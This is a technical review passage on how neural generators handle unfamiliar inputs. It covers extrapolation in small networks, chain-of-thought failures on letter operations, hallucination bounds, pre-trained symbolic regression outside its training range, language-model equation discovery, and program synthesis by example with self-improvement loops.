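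The drift has known exceptions. One is adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to make a network fail. Another is simple networks that predict a number, whose outputs can move ever further from anything in the training data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks to compute x² from examples between −3 and 3. A network built from ReLU units, which are linear on each side of a threshold, extends its last straight segment indefinitely. If that segment follows the slope of the curve at 3, the network gives 27 for an input of 6, instead of 36. A network built from GELU units, which are common in language models, gave about 1,100 for an input of 200, instead of 40,000. Sigmoid units have bounded outputs, so their network levelled off, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

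Rocha and colleagues argue that both findings are correct, each in its own setting. Divergence requires an unbounded output and occurs in networks that do not rescale their internal signals. A softmax output cannot diverge because its probabilities must add up to one, and normalisation layers keep internal signals within bounds. Language models have both features, so convergence is more relevant to most generators. Convergence may also be harder to notice, since a plausible default looks less suspicious than an extreme number.

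### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

Most unfamiliar inputs contain something familiar, and a model can fall back on that part. Bau and Andreas (2021), in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, studied small language models on text that takes an unexpected turn, such as "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate". One could predict the next word from the last word alone, or from everything before it. The models' predictions resembled a combination of the two, proportional to

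P(next | earlier words)^a × P(next | last word)^b,

with a and b between 0 and 1. In English, Finnish, Mandarin and artificial languages, this mixture predicted the models' behaviour better than either part alone. A model can therefore lose track of how the parts of an input fit together while still responding to each one.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found similar failures in chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on two operations on short strings of letters. Rotation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and shifting moves the first letter to the end. Rotating APPL gives NCCY, and shifting that gives CCYN. Because the training data contained nothing else, Zhao and colleagues knew exactly what was unfamiliar to the models.

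The models were always right on the combinations they had trained on. Models trained on every pair of operations except two shifts in a row always gave the correct intermediate string for two shifts, but gave the correct final answer in only 0.01 per cent of cases. Models trained only on rotating and then shifting always gave the correct answer when the order was reversed, because the order does not affect the result, but their written steps were always wrong. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, makes the general point in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that writing out steps improves accuracy, but the text does not necessarily describe accurately what happens inside the model.

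In individual failures, a model's output can still depend on the input but resemble the training data. One model had trained only on strings of letters from A to M and was tested on shifting and then rotating NNNQ. The correct steps are NNQN and then AADA. The model first wrote AACE, which uses only letters from A to M, and then NNPR, which is the correct rotation of AACE. Another model had trained only on four-letter strings and had to rotate and then shift IGLLQ. The correct answer is TYYDV, but the model gave TYYV, a four-letter string that is the correct answer for the first four letters, IGLL.

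A model trained on four-letter strings never produced a fully correct response for strings of two, three, five or six letters. Small changes to the training data helped considerably. Grouping and cutting the training text to vary its effective length improved results on other lengths. For unfamiliar combinations of operations, performance improved quickly with further training in which only about 0.015 per cent of the data showed the new combination.

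In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* (August 2025), Goedecke objected to drawing broad conclusions from this work. He argued that following a fixed sequence of letter operations is computation, whereas reasoning involves choosing between approaches and abandoning bad ones. He also objected that a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to represent reasoning models, and that the paper doesn't compare the model with people, who also do worse outside their fields.

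The revised paper partly addresses the objection about size by including models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, as well as fine-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. On new combinations of familiar operations, LLaMA3-8B was right 8.5 per cent of the time and Qwen3-14B 0.01 per cent. Both were always right on two-step problems like those in their fine-tuning data and almost always wrong on one-step and three-step problems. Both had just been fine-tuned on a narrow task for 24,000 steps, so their results show how rigid such training can make a model. They are weaker evidence of how a general-purpose model without that training handles unfamiliar problems.

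The paper's theorem also leaves open whether a model will fail on unfamiliar problems. It states that test loss is at most the training loss plus 2BΔ and a small sampling term, where B is the largest possible loss and Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how far apart the training and test distributions are. Under a complete support shift, Δ is 1, so the limit is at least twice the largest possible loss and rules out no outcome.

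There is also evidence that written steps can help a model generalise beyond its training data. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) prove that if a model has learned the individual steps, its error on a chain it has never seen is at most a constant times the sum of its errors on those steps. The constant depends on the length of each step but not on the number of steps. The reasoning resembles adding up failure rates. If each of ten steps goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, the chain fails at most 10 per cent of the time. In experiments on symbolic problems and school mathematics, models trained with written steps could handle longer chains than they were trained on, provided the text recorded the current state.

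The theorem fits the failure on letters from N to Z, because the individual steps there were unfamiliar, and the bound adds an error term for each unfamiliar step. The failure on new pairs of familiar operations is harder to reconcile with it. One likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues' models were trained on each operation only in a few fixed two-step patterns. The models could fit those patterns by linking the whole question to the answer instead of learning a reusable step.

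### Why errors also occur on familiar inputs

A model can also give wrong answers when the input is familiar. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a pretrained model will make errors wherever valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart, even if its training data contain no errors and the questions come from the same distribution as those data.

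Their proof turns the model into a classifier. Let V be the set of valid strings and E the set of plausible but wrong ones, with |V| and |E| members. The classifier accepts a string if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Its test consists half of valid strings, drawn as in the training data, and half of wrong strings, drawn evenly from E. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

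where the error rate is the probability that the model generates a wrong string, and δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability that the model and the training data give to the accepted strings.

Suppose the classifier accepts a share a of the wrong strings and rejects a share r of the valid text, so its misclassification rate is (a + r)/2. Each accepted wrong string has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they have at least a of the model's probability. If the model is well calibrated, the rejected strings have about r. Each rejected string has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid strings account for at most |V|/|E| of that, and wrong strings account for the rest. Adding the probabilities of the accepted and rejected wrong strings gives the bound.

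Birthdays are a good example because nothing else about a person reveals the date. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of valid answers to errors, |V|/|E|, is small. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. A question about a birthday is ordinary, so a test for unfamiliar inputs might not flag it.

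Other errors occur when a model is poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which contains one. Language models process tokens instead of single letters, which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues infer from this that unfamiliarity was probably not the main cause.

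A finished system can still avoid such errors despite the bound. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, though it is badly calibrated as a model of text. Later training can teach a model to abstain more selectively, but common tests discourage abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing always had a higher expected score.

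"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and awarding 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a mistake. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. Kang and colleagues' rewards of 2 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for a mistake correspond to t = 0.6.

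Pass@k also rewards guessing, because an abstention never counts as correct. This does little harm when the checker is reliable, since a wrong guess wastes only one sample. But a model that abstains can be more useful than one that always proposes something plausible if the checker is weak.

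## Formulas inferred from numerical data

Symbolic regression means finding a formula that fits a table of numbers. The number-pair problem is a tiny case of it. In a more realistic case, a physicist has a few hundred measurements of an electric charge q, the field E around it and the force F on it, and wants to recover the law F = qE. Ordinary regression adjusts only the constants in a formula whose shape is chosen beforehand, such as a straight line, while symbolic regression has to find the shape too. Symbolic regression is convenient for studying unfamiliar inputs because researchers can sample a known formula at new points and see whether a generator still finds it.

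Traditional methods search for a formula by building candidates from operators such as +, ×, log and sin, fitting any constants numerically, and keeping the candidates that match the data. An exhaustive search tries every formula up to some small size. Genetic programming keeps a population of formulas, favours those with low error, and makes new ones by exchanging parts between them. PySR is a leading example. The number of possible formulas, like the number of possible programs, grows exponentially with length, so the search is slow, and it must start from scratch for each new table of data.

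### Mapping data points straight to a formula

With a pre-trained transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models), most of this work happens earlier, during training. Its developers train it on millions of random formulas and their values at random points, just as one would train the number-pair generator.

*Neural Symbolic Regression that Scales* (2021) introduced an early example, NeSymReS, which was trained on 100 million equations. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) describes how it handles a new table. The network encodes the points as an internal representation. It then writes, one token at a time, a skeleton such as sin(x₁) + c × x₂, where c is an unknown constant. A numerical optimiser, BFGS, then chooses the value of c that fits the points best. The system does this for several skeletons and compares their fit.

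A skeleton alone can be a poor guide, because it can trace very different curves with different constants. In *End-to-end symbolic regression with transformers*, Kamienny, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a model, E2E, to predict the constants too, so that BFGS only has to refine them. When the target was sin(10x) × exp(0.1y), E2E predicted sin(9.9x) × exp(0.1y), and BFGS corrected the 9.9 to 10. When BFGS started from random constants instead, it produced a wrong formula, even though the skeleton was right.

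In both systems the transformer is the generator, the table is the conditioning input, and the fit to the data is the checker. The transformer's advantage is speed. A model built like E2E took about 0.3 seconds per formula on a graphics processor, compared with 3.8 seconds for PySR and 61 for a search through small formulas on an ordinary processor. But the transformer's training points had to come from a limited range. Every coordinate lay between −10 and 10 for NeSymReS and between −5 and 5 for SymFormer, a similar model. Over 99 per cent of E2E's training points lay between −3 and 3.

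### Moving the points without changing the formula

Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression*, tested what happens outside these ranges. They used the 144 known formulas in SRBench, a standard benchmark drawn mostly from physics. For each formula, they sampled 255 points from the whole range of the model's training data, 255 from a smaller box within that range, and 255 from a box wholly outside it. They counted a formula as recovered if the model's answer differed from it by at most an added constant or a constant factor.

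The correct formula is the same in all three conditions, so any drop in recovery comes from the change in input, not from an unfamiliar answer. The table gives the percentage of formulas each method recovered.

| | Whole training range | Smaller box inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeSymReS | 31 | 24 | 4 |
| SymFormer | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| E2E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TPSR (E2E plus tree search) | 35 | 32 | 6 |
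| Exhaustive search | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| PySR | 45 | 44 | 40 |
| Polynomial regression | 13 | 13 | 13 |

NeSymReS and SymFormer also cannot take more variables than they were trained on (three and two, respectively), and some SRBench formulas have more. On subsets matched to these limits, NeSymReS recovered 62, 49 and 8 per cent, and SymFormer 52, 24 and 0 per cent. Both models therefore do much better on familiar data than the table suggests, and their decline is just as steep.

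The smaller drop, from the whole range to a box inside it, is harder to interpret. NeSymReS trained on points from randomly placed boxes within its range, so a small box should resemble its training data. The drop is more likely to occur because a small box covers less of the curve. Near zero, for example, sin(sin(t)) looks like a straight line. The exhaustive search still recovers 35 per cent from the small boxes because it can compare each candidate with the exact values.

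PySR, a genetic programming system with no training data, also does slightly worse outside the range. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can happen. Genetic programming moves towards formulas with low error, and the location of the data points affects which wrong formulas have low error. Exhaustive search tries the same formulas wherever the points lie, so it will find the true formula if that formula is small enough.

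### Why guided search ends below plain enumeration

TPSR combines a pre-trained model with a search. On data within the training range, it recovers 35 per cent of the formulas, while E2E alone recovers none. Outside that range, it recovers 6 per cent, far fewer than a search that uses no trained model.

Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-based Planning for Symbolic Regression*, describe how TPSR works. It writes a formula one token at a time and looks ahead before choosing each token, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Suppose it is choosing the first token. TPSR considers only the three tokens that E2E rates most probable. To evaluate one of these, it has E2E write the rest of the formula, lets BFGS fit the constants, and computes the reward

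1/(1 + error) + λ × exp(−l/L),

where the error is the mean squared error relative to the size of the data, l is the formula's length in tokens, L is the maximum length, and λ sets how much a short formula is worth. The reward then counts towards the token that led to it. In the next round, TPSR prefers tokens that have earned high rewards, that it has rarely tried, or that E2E considers probable.

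E2E therefore determines which tokens the search can consider, how often it tries them, and which formulas it uses to score them. All three can go wrong at once when the data points are unlike E2E's training data. As with top-k sampling, if the right next token is not among E2E's top three, the search cannot reach the correct formula from that partial formula, however many rounds it runs. If the right token is among the three but E2E completes the formula badly, the token earns a low reward and the search turns to other tokens.

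Small losses at each step add up. Suppose the correct formula has 20 tokens, and the right token is among the top three 98 per cent of the time at each step. The search can then reach the whole formula about 67 per cent of the time. If the figure for each step falls to 80 per cent, it can reach the formula only about 1 per cent of the time. (These rates are invented and treat the steps as independent.)

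The right formula would usually earn the highest reward if the search produced it. With λ = 0.1, which Shojaee and colleagues recommend, and an assumed maximum length of 200 tokens, the three-token formula q × E fits perfectly and scores about 1.10. A 40-token formula with an error of 0.001 scores about 1.08. The problem is therefore more likely to lie in the proposals than in the scoring. Voigt and colleagues also consider unreliable guidance from E2E the likely cause of the decline.

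Exhaustive search does not use a trained model for guidance. It tests every formula with up to four operators against the data, wherever the points lie, and solves essentially only these. On familiar data, TPSR recovered nearly 80 per cent of these simpler formulas and about 40 per cent of those with five to eight operators, which are mostly out of reach for exhaustive search. Both methods recovered 35 per cent in total, but exhaustive search did better on the simpler formulas and TPSR on the longer ones, so the trained model is useful when the data resemble its training data.

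### Falling back on enumeration

A system can limit the damage by alternating between the two searches, testing one candidate from enumeration and then one from the trained model. It can still succeed quickly on familiar data. If enumeration alone would find the right formula after N candidates, the combined search finds it after at most 2N, even on unfamiliar data. TPSR has no such guarantee because every candidate it considers depends on E2E.

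The fallback need not enumerate formulas in strict order. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes a search that draws a formula's layout at random, without any learned preference, and then tries every way of filling in the operators. This method took 61 seconds per formula in the speed comparison. PySR took under 4 seconds and recovered more formulas than exhaustive search in all three conditions, so it is usually the better fallback. A few seconds hardly matter for a single scientific data set, so the trained model loses its main advantage, speed. Speed matters more when fitting formulas to millions of tables.

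Falling back on a search without a trained model protects against unfamiliar points, but such a search still rarely recovers complicated formulas. On ERBench, a benchmark of 1,000 secret formulas, Kahlmeyer and colleagues found that PySR, one such search, recovered 29 per cent, while E2E and two other search methods recovered essentially none. On a set of physics formulas, PySR recovered almost all of those with one to three operators and almost none of those with more than 13.

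### Longer formulas and over-specific candidates

Formula length gives some evidence of how the generators fail. The true formulas stay the same when the points move outside the training range, but some models write longer ones. The next table compares the whole training range with the outside condition. It also gives R², a measure of accuracy that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. One column gives R² on new points from the box used to fit the formula, and the other gives R² on points from a different region.

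| | Operators per formula | R², same box | R², different region |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeSymReS | 4.2 → 6.4 | 0.39 → 0.16 | 0.37 → 0.07 |
| SymFormer | 5.1 → 9.3 | 0.20 → 0.06 | 0.18 → 0.00 |
| TPSR | 13.6 → 16.5 | 0.75 → 0.56 | 0.57 → 0.24 |
| E2E | 20.4 → 20.8 | 0.56 → 0.56 | 0.39 → 0.37 |
| Exhaustive search | 4.1 → 4.2 | 0.52 → 0.58 | 0.47 → 0.47 |
| PySR | 7.2 → 7.8 | 0.65 → 0.79 | 0.61 → 0.62 |

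The extra operators in the first three rows could mean that the candidates are over-specific. This is most likely for TPSR, because outside the training range its formulas are longer and still fit the box moderately well, but do much worse elsewhere.

The evidence from NeSymReS and SymFormer is weaker, because an over-specific formula should fit the data it was inferred from, and most of theirs do not. Even on formulas with few enough variables for SymFormer, its R² within the box fell from 0.87 to 0.26. A checker that measures fit would reject most of these candidates, so they mainly waste samples. The average length may also have risen partly because fewer formulas were recovered. Recovered formulas tend to be short, so losing them raises the average even if the failures are no longer than before.

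E2E's formulas are long and over-specific even on familiar data, with about 20 operators each. This is partly because Kamienny and colleagues trained it on formulas in which they had multiplied the variables by random constants and added further constants to them. E2E also rescales its inputs, so its formulas need more constants to undo the rescaling.

### What predictive accuracy hides

Voigt and colleagues illustrate E2E's behaviour with the law F = qE. From points across its training range, it wrote 0.998qE, which is right up to a constant factor. From a smaller box inside the range, it wrote

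1.01qE + 0.002q⁴ + 0.002E³,

and from a box outside the range,

1.02qE + 0.014q − 0.039E.

All three formulas are accurate near the points used to fit them. If q and E are both 2, the second formula gives 4.09 instead of 4. If both are 10, it gives 123 instead of 100. The third formula stays within 2 per cent in both cases, but it is physically wrong because it predicts a force on a particle with no charge.

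To find out how such a model can be accurate without finding the law, Voigt and colleagues tried fitting one skeleton to many laws. They grouped physics formulas from the Feynman lectures by number of variables. In each group, they ran E2E on one randomly chosen problem, kept the skeleton it wrote, and refitted only the constants to the data from each of the other problems.

For the 14 two-variable formulas, a single skeleton with 12 constants reached an average R² of 0.989. In the four-variable group, one skeleton fitted a coordinate change from special relativity with an R² of 0.992, the average energy of a quantum oscillator with 0.999, and the position of a centre of mass with 0.958. These laws have nothing in common that would justify a shared formula, so the skeleton is acting as a flexible curve, like a polynomial with many constants.

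The result is less striking for more variables. The average R² was 0.736 for three variables and 0.679 for four, while ordinary quadratic polynomials averaged 0.882 and 0.891. E2E's skeletons are therefore not especially good as flexible curves. But the two-variable result shows that a high R² can be almost no evidence that a formula is the right one.

E2E recovers no formulas in any condition, but its accuracy within the box stays at 0.56 when the points move outside its training range. This is possible because new points from the same box test only whether the formula follows the curve there, and a flexible formula can do that without the right structure. A checker based on such a test has a high rate of false acceptance, so few of the candidates it accepts are right when p is low, because the share that are right is p/(p + f).

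How well a method appears to perform can depend on the measure used. Shojaee and colleagues found that TPSR solved 95 per cent of Feynman problems with an R² above 0.99, compared with 85 per cent for E2E with sampling. But on SRBench, which includes these problems, TPSR recovered at most 35 per cent of the formulas.

Testing a formula outside the region it was fitted to is a better check. In an example from Kahlmeyer and colleagues, an object cools to room temperature. A polynomial fitted to the first 35 minutes of data matches that data closely, but then predicts that the object will become colder than the room. Testing on distant data can still miss a mistake. For large x and slightly noisy data, x² and x² + log x are practically indistinguishable, even though the logarithm may be the scientifically important part.

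Recovery avoids these problems, but researchers can measure it only when they already know the true formula. They can use it to decide which method to trust, but not to check whether a newly proposed law is correct. That check requires data from outside the range used to fit the law, preferably from conditions where the rival formulas give different predictions.

### Small changes to y = x²

Voigt and colleagues used one of the simplest formulas, y = x², to rule out the possibility that a model fails outside its range only because the SRBench formulas are complicated. They changed the data in small steps by moving the points along the x-axis, stretching or compressing their range, adding random noise to the outputs, and changing how the points were spread within the range.

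Recovery rates for NeSymReS and SymFormer were high at the original position but fell sharply with even small changes in the points' position or scale. TF4SR, another pre-trained transformer, tolerated some changes of scale but not of position. Even slight noise stopped nearly all the models from finding the formula. NeSymReS and SymFormer tolerated large changes in how the points were distributed, provided the points stayed within the original range. The models were therefore more sensitive to where the points lay than to their relative frequency, which fits the distinction between a support shift and a density shift.

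### Rescaling the inputs

One possible remedy is standardisation, which subtracts the average from each input and divides by the standard deviation, so that any set of points is centred on zero with the same spread. Kamienny and colleagues built this into E2E, expecting it to make the model insensitive to the scale of the inputs. Voigt and colleagues argue that it does not solve the problem, because it changes the numbers without removing the unfamiliar structure.

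Suppose x is spread evenly between 40 and 60. The average is 50 and the standard deviation is about 5.8, so x = 5.8z + 50, where z is the standardised input. In terms of z, x² becomes roughly 33z² + 577z + 2,500, which is still a quadratic, so a model trained on quadratics may identify it. But sin(x) becomes sin(5.8z + 50), a wave with a different frequency and starting point from sin(z), and the model may never have learned to connect it with a sine.

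Their own experiment only partly supports the argument. They trained two versions of a model with 86 million parameters, the same size as E2E, and tested them on evenly spread points. Without standardisation, the model recovered 35 per cent of the SRBench formulas on points from its whole training range, 37 per cent in smaller boxes inside that range and 9 per cent outside it. With standardisation, it recovered 23, 26 and 23 per cent. Standardisation thus removed most of the drop outside the training range, but it lowered recovery on familiar data by about a third, and the results were still below the exhaustive search's 35 per cent.

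Every formula that the standardised model recovered outside its range was one it could also recover inside it. These formulas consisted mainly of products, quotients and simple powers. The formulas it could recover only inside the range contained sines and cosines or more complicated fractions, such as 1/(x₂/x₁ + 1/x₀). This matches the explanation based on x² and sin(x). Standardisation helps when a formula keeps a recognisable shape after rescaling, as many physical laws do.

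### New formulas within the familiar range

In *Can Test-time Computation Mitigate Reproduction Bias in Neural Symbolic Regression?*, Sato and Sato (2025) trained a NeSymReS model on 100,000 equations with a limited set of operators, then tested it on 150 formulas whose structures did not appear in training. They kept the points in the usual range, so the test was of unfamiliar answers rather than unfamiliar inputs. Over 97 per cent of the formulas the model wrote had structures copied from the training data. None of these could be correct, because they chose the operators so that different structures always represented different functions.

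In a more realistic test with 1.5 million training formulas and a wider set of operators, TF4SR still copied most of the time. Fewer than 6 per cent of its formulas had a new structure, not counting differences in constants. Adding training data helped at first and then made little difference.

More searching did not reliably solve the problem. TPSR produced many more new structures, but its formulas fitted the data less well. Increasing the number of candidates per table from 5 to 150 improved the fit, but the model kept copying. New structures are therefore useful only if the generator can identify which ones suit the data. Sato and Sato's own method improved both novelty and fit by giving the model parts of formulas that had fitted well as hints.

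Experiments by Voigt and colleagues suggest that models rely heavily, but not entirely, on copying formulas from their training data. About half of the Feynman formulas appeared in their own model's training data, and the model recovered about half of the whole set. Of the formulas it recovered, 83 per cent had appeared in training, which implies that it recovered about 80 per cent of the familiar formulas and 17 per cent of the new ones. The new formulas may also have been longer, in which case the comparison overstates the effect of novelty.

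All of these results come from small models. The five methods that Voigt and colleagues compared date from 2021 to 2023, and their main comparison uses a single benchmark of short and medium-length formulas. A larger training range would presumably have moved the point of failure. Voigt and colleagues' own models also recovered more formulas on familiar data as the training set grew from 1 to 16 million expressions. The results show that this generation of models depends heavily on its training range, but not how far a much larger model would share the problem.

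### Equation discovery with large language models

More recent systems use general-purpose language models as generators. The prompt usually contains the data, a description of the problem and the names of the variables. The model proposes an equation, an optimiser fits its constants, and the system returns the error so that the model can try again. A model trained on physics textbooks has useful knowledge for this task, but it may also recognise a famous problem and recall the answer without using the data.

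*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 239 problems designed to make it harder for a model to recall the equations. In 111 of them, a known physics equation is solved for a different variable, so that the answer has a less common form. The other 128 combine known scientific terms with invented but plausible ones. Each method could call its language model 1,000 times per problem. The best result was 31.5 per cent correct on the rearranged equations and 28.1 per cent on those with invented terms. On the original Feynman problems, the error fell sharply within the first few attempts, which Shojaee and colleagues take as a sign that the model was remembering the equations. Even without any data, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, solved 7 per cent of the rearranged problems.

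The clearest evidence of recall comes from *LLM-ACES* (2026), which tested Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 63 systems of equations describing change over time. The model recovered 17 of them exactly when the variables had their usual names, but only 2 when the names were uninformative and the numbers were unchanged. As in the study by Voigt and colleagues, the input became less familiar while the correct answers stayed the same, though here the unfamiliar part was the wording. The drop suggests that the model relied much more on the names than on the data.

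Other results on rearranged and invented equations are also low. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), every method compared on LLM-SRBench found the correct structure in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. That paper used GPT-5 to judge whether two equations matched, while Shojaee and colleagues used the older GPT-4o, so the scores are not directly comparable. *A-SR* (2026) notes that even this benchmark does not rule out recall, since a rearranged equation can keep recognisable parts and a description can reveal the kind of law to expect. The true rate of discovery from data alone could therefore be lower than the scores.

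One result, however, suggests that training on the task itself can correct much of a general-purpose model's weakness at inferring structure from numbers. *SymbolicLM* (2026) trained a language model for symbolic regression on a large set of synthetic problems modelled on physics. On the Feynman formulas, which came from outside this training set, the model found the exact skeleton 58 per cent of the time, well above what the earlier transformers achieved. But a correct skeleton is an easier target than a full formula, and the model may have seen these equations in its original training.

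Another approach gives the language model less control over the answer. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) uses a language model to steer PySR, and also tests a version in which the language model writes the equations. In principle, if the search can still try formulas to which the language model assigns low probability, poor guidance slows the search but does not rule out the right formula, as E2E's choice of three tokens can.

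The pattern therefore partly holds for language models. They recover far fewer equations when a problem loses its familiar form or names, and a good numerical fit is no better evidence of a correct law than it was for E2E. These experiments did not move the data points while keeping the wording fixed, so they do not establish whether language models have a sharp numerical boundary like NeSymReS's. The models named in the tests of recall are also much weaker than the best models available in late 2026, which may be better at working from the numbers but may also remember more equations.

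## Programs inferred from input-output examples

In programming by example, the answer can be any program, not just a formula as in symbolic regression, and the examples can be lists, text or pictures as well as numbers. In 2024, Li and Ellis measured how well language models infer programs from examples, on both familiar and unfamiliar problems. The models they used are now old, but later systems use a remedy similar to theirs for unfamiliar problems.

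Li and Ellis studied three kinds of problem. In list problems, the goal is to find a function that turns one list of whole numbers into another, for example by removing duplicates. Text problems are spreadsheet edits, such as reformatting dates. In graphics problems, the goal is to write a program that reproduces a line drawing by moving a simulated pen. The model could read only text, so they divided each drawing into a 32-by-32 grid and gave the darkness of each square as a digit from 0 to 9.

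### Training a model to work backwards from examples

Models trained only on ordinary code did poorly on these problems. Fine-tuning them requires many programs paired with inputs and outputs, and no large collection of such pairs existed, so Li and Ellis made one. They started with a small seed set of solved problems (50 for lists, 40 for text and 200 for graphics). They showed a language model a few of these at a time and had it write similar programs, along with inputs for them. They then ran each program to get its outputs, so every program was a correct answer to its own examples.

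Li and Ellis fine-tuned DeepSeekCoder, an open code model, in versions with 7 and 33 billion parameters. They used about 10,000 generated programs each for lists and text, and 32,000 for graphics. To solve a new problem, the system sampled many programs and kept those that matched the examples.

The larger model solved 82 per cent of the text problems, compared with 33 per cent for FlashFill. At least one sample was correct for 88 per cent of the problems, so for six per cent the system had generated a correct program but returned a wrong one that also fitted the examples.

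The fine-tuned model almost never wrote a correct program on the first try. To reach these scores, it needed tens or hundreds of samples, which took a few minutes on one graphics processor. The proposal mass p was therefore often only a few per cent or less, even on familiar problems.

### What predicts success

To find out why some problems needed more samples than others, Li and Ellis compared the number of samples with the program's length, its prior probability under the synthetic training data, and q(y | x), the probability that the fine-tuned model gave the program after reading the examples.

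The best predictor of the number of samples was q(y | x), while program length correlated poorly with the number of samples. If length had been the best predictor, the model would have resembled an enumeration that tries short programs first. If it had been the probability under the training data, the model would have been sampling common training programs and ignoring the examples, as a model does when it drifts to its fallback distribution.

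A program with a probability of one in 1,000 takes 1,000 samples to find on average, so the number of samples needed has to follow q(y | x) unless many other programs are also correct. The more informative finding is that the other two quantities predicted this number less well, which is evidence that the model was using the examples. The result doesn't explain why the model gives some correct programs a much lower probability than others, as Li and Ellis acknowledge.

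### Retraining on solved problems

Li and Ellis then used test problems that differed from the seed. For text editing, they took the seed from SyGuS instead of PROSE, a harder set of problems published by Microsoft. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on PROSE fell from 76 to 59 per cent. Both figures are for PROSE problems, so most of the fall must come from the training data, though the exact problems may differ slightly because 40 of the 100 PROSE problems had served as the first model's seed. For graphics, the seed programs had at most 12 lines and the test required longer ones. The model solved only a handful of problems, and only with many samples.

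Li and Ellis propose a remedy they call adaptation, which requires new problems but not their solutions. The fine-tuned model attempts the new problems, and they add any program that passes the checks to the seed. They then generate new training data from the enlarged seed, fine-tune the model again, and repeat. One solved problem can lead to many similar training programs, which move the training data closer to the new problems and may let the model solve more of them.

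Adaptation raised accuracy by around ten percentage points or more in all three domains. For text and lists, this was a relative gain of about 16 per cent, which would take text editing from 59 to roughly 69 per cent, still short of 76. On graphics, the number of solved problems nearly tripled, but there were only 31 test problems, so each one changed accuracy by about three percentage points. The text result is probably too high, because some PROSE problems have so few examples that Li and Ellis used all the test cases, including those normally reserved for final evaluation, to decide which solutions could join the seed.

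The loop worked on problems similar to ones the model could already sometimes solve. It failed on graphics problems unlike these because it never produced a correct program to start from. A model whose seed included long programs could solve them, so they were not too hard for this kind of network. Li and Ellis suggest adding problems of intermediate difficulty as stepping stones.

They also argue that a language model's tendency to over-generate can help here. A model that spreads its guesses over many unlikely possibilities is unreliable when people take its first answer, but a checker can discard the bad guesses and keep a rare good one. Unfamiliar problems mostly became harder to solve rather than impossible, which gave adaptation a starting point. The argument is convincing for programs that fail the examples, since each wastes only one sample. It is weaker for wrong programs that pass,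 which already lowered the system's score by six points on familiar text problems and make up a larger share of the accepted programs as p falls.

### Learning from failed attempts

A loop that learns only from successes learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) address this in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* with a system called SOAR, which they tested on a collection of puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

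SOAR also trains on failed programs, through hindsight relabelling. Suppose a puzzle requires rotating the grid 90 degrees, but the program flips it instead. The program fails that puzzle but solves a different one, which has the same input grids and the flipped grids as outputs. SOAR runs the program to create this new puzzle, then adds the puzzle and the program to its training data.

For each puzzle, SOAR samples 3,000 programs and then makes 3,000 attempts to repair the promising ones. For each repair, the model receives the outputs of the program it is repairing. SOAR chooses the final answer by a weighted vote, giving more weight to programs that fit more of the examples. It then fine-tunes the model on the results and searches again. The table gives the percentage of 400 test puzzles solved at each stage.

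| Model | One attempt | Search, no retraining | Retrained on its own attempts | Retrained on all models' attempts | Further retrained on the test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 1.0 | 14.3 | 19.9 | 33.0 | 36.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 1.0 | 19.9 | 24.5 | 39.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 1.5 | 25.3 | 28.0 | 41.1 | 44.4 |
| Qwen 72B | 1.8 | 25.6 | 34.6 | 39.8 | 44.9 |
| Mistral Large | 2.5 | 26.3 | 28.5 | 40.1 | 45.5 |

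The final stage uses the examples in the test puzzles but not the puzzles' answers. Combining the votes of all five models raised the total to 52 per cent.

For most of the five models, pooling all their attempts produced the largest gain from retraining. The 7-billion-parameter model gained about 6 points from its own attempts and another 13 from the pooled ones, so much of its improvement came from other models, most of them larger. The larger models also gained from the pool, so the variety of attempts probably mattered too. The comparison is not exact, because the pooled data also included later rounds of search.

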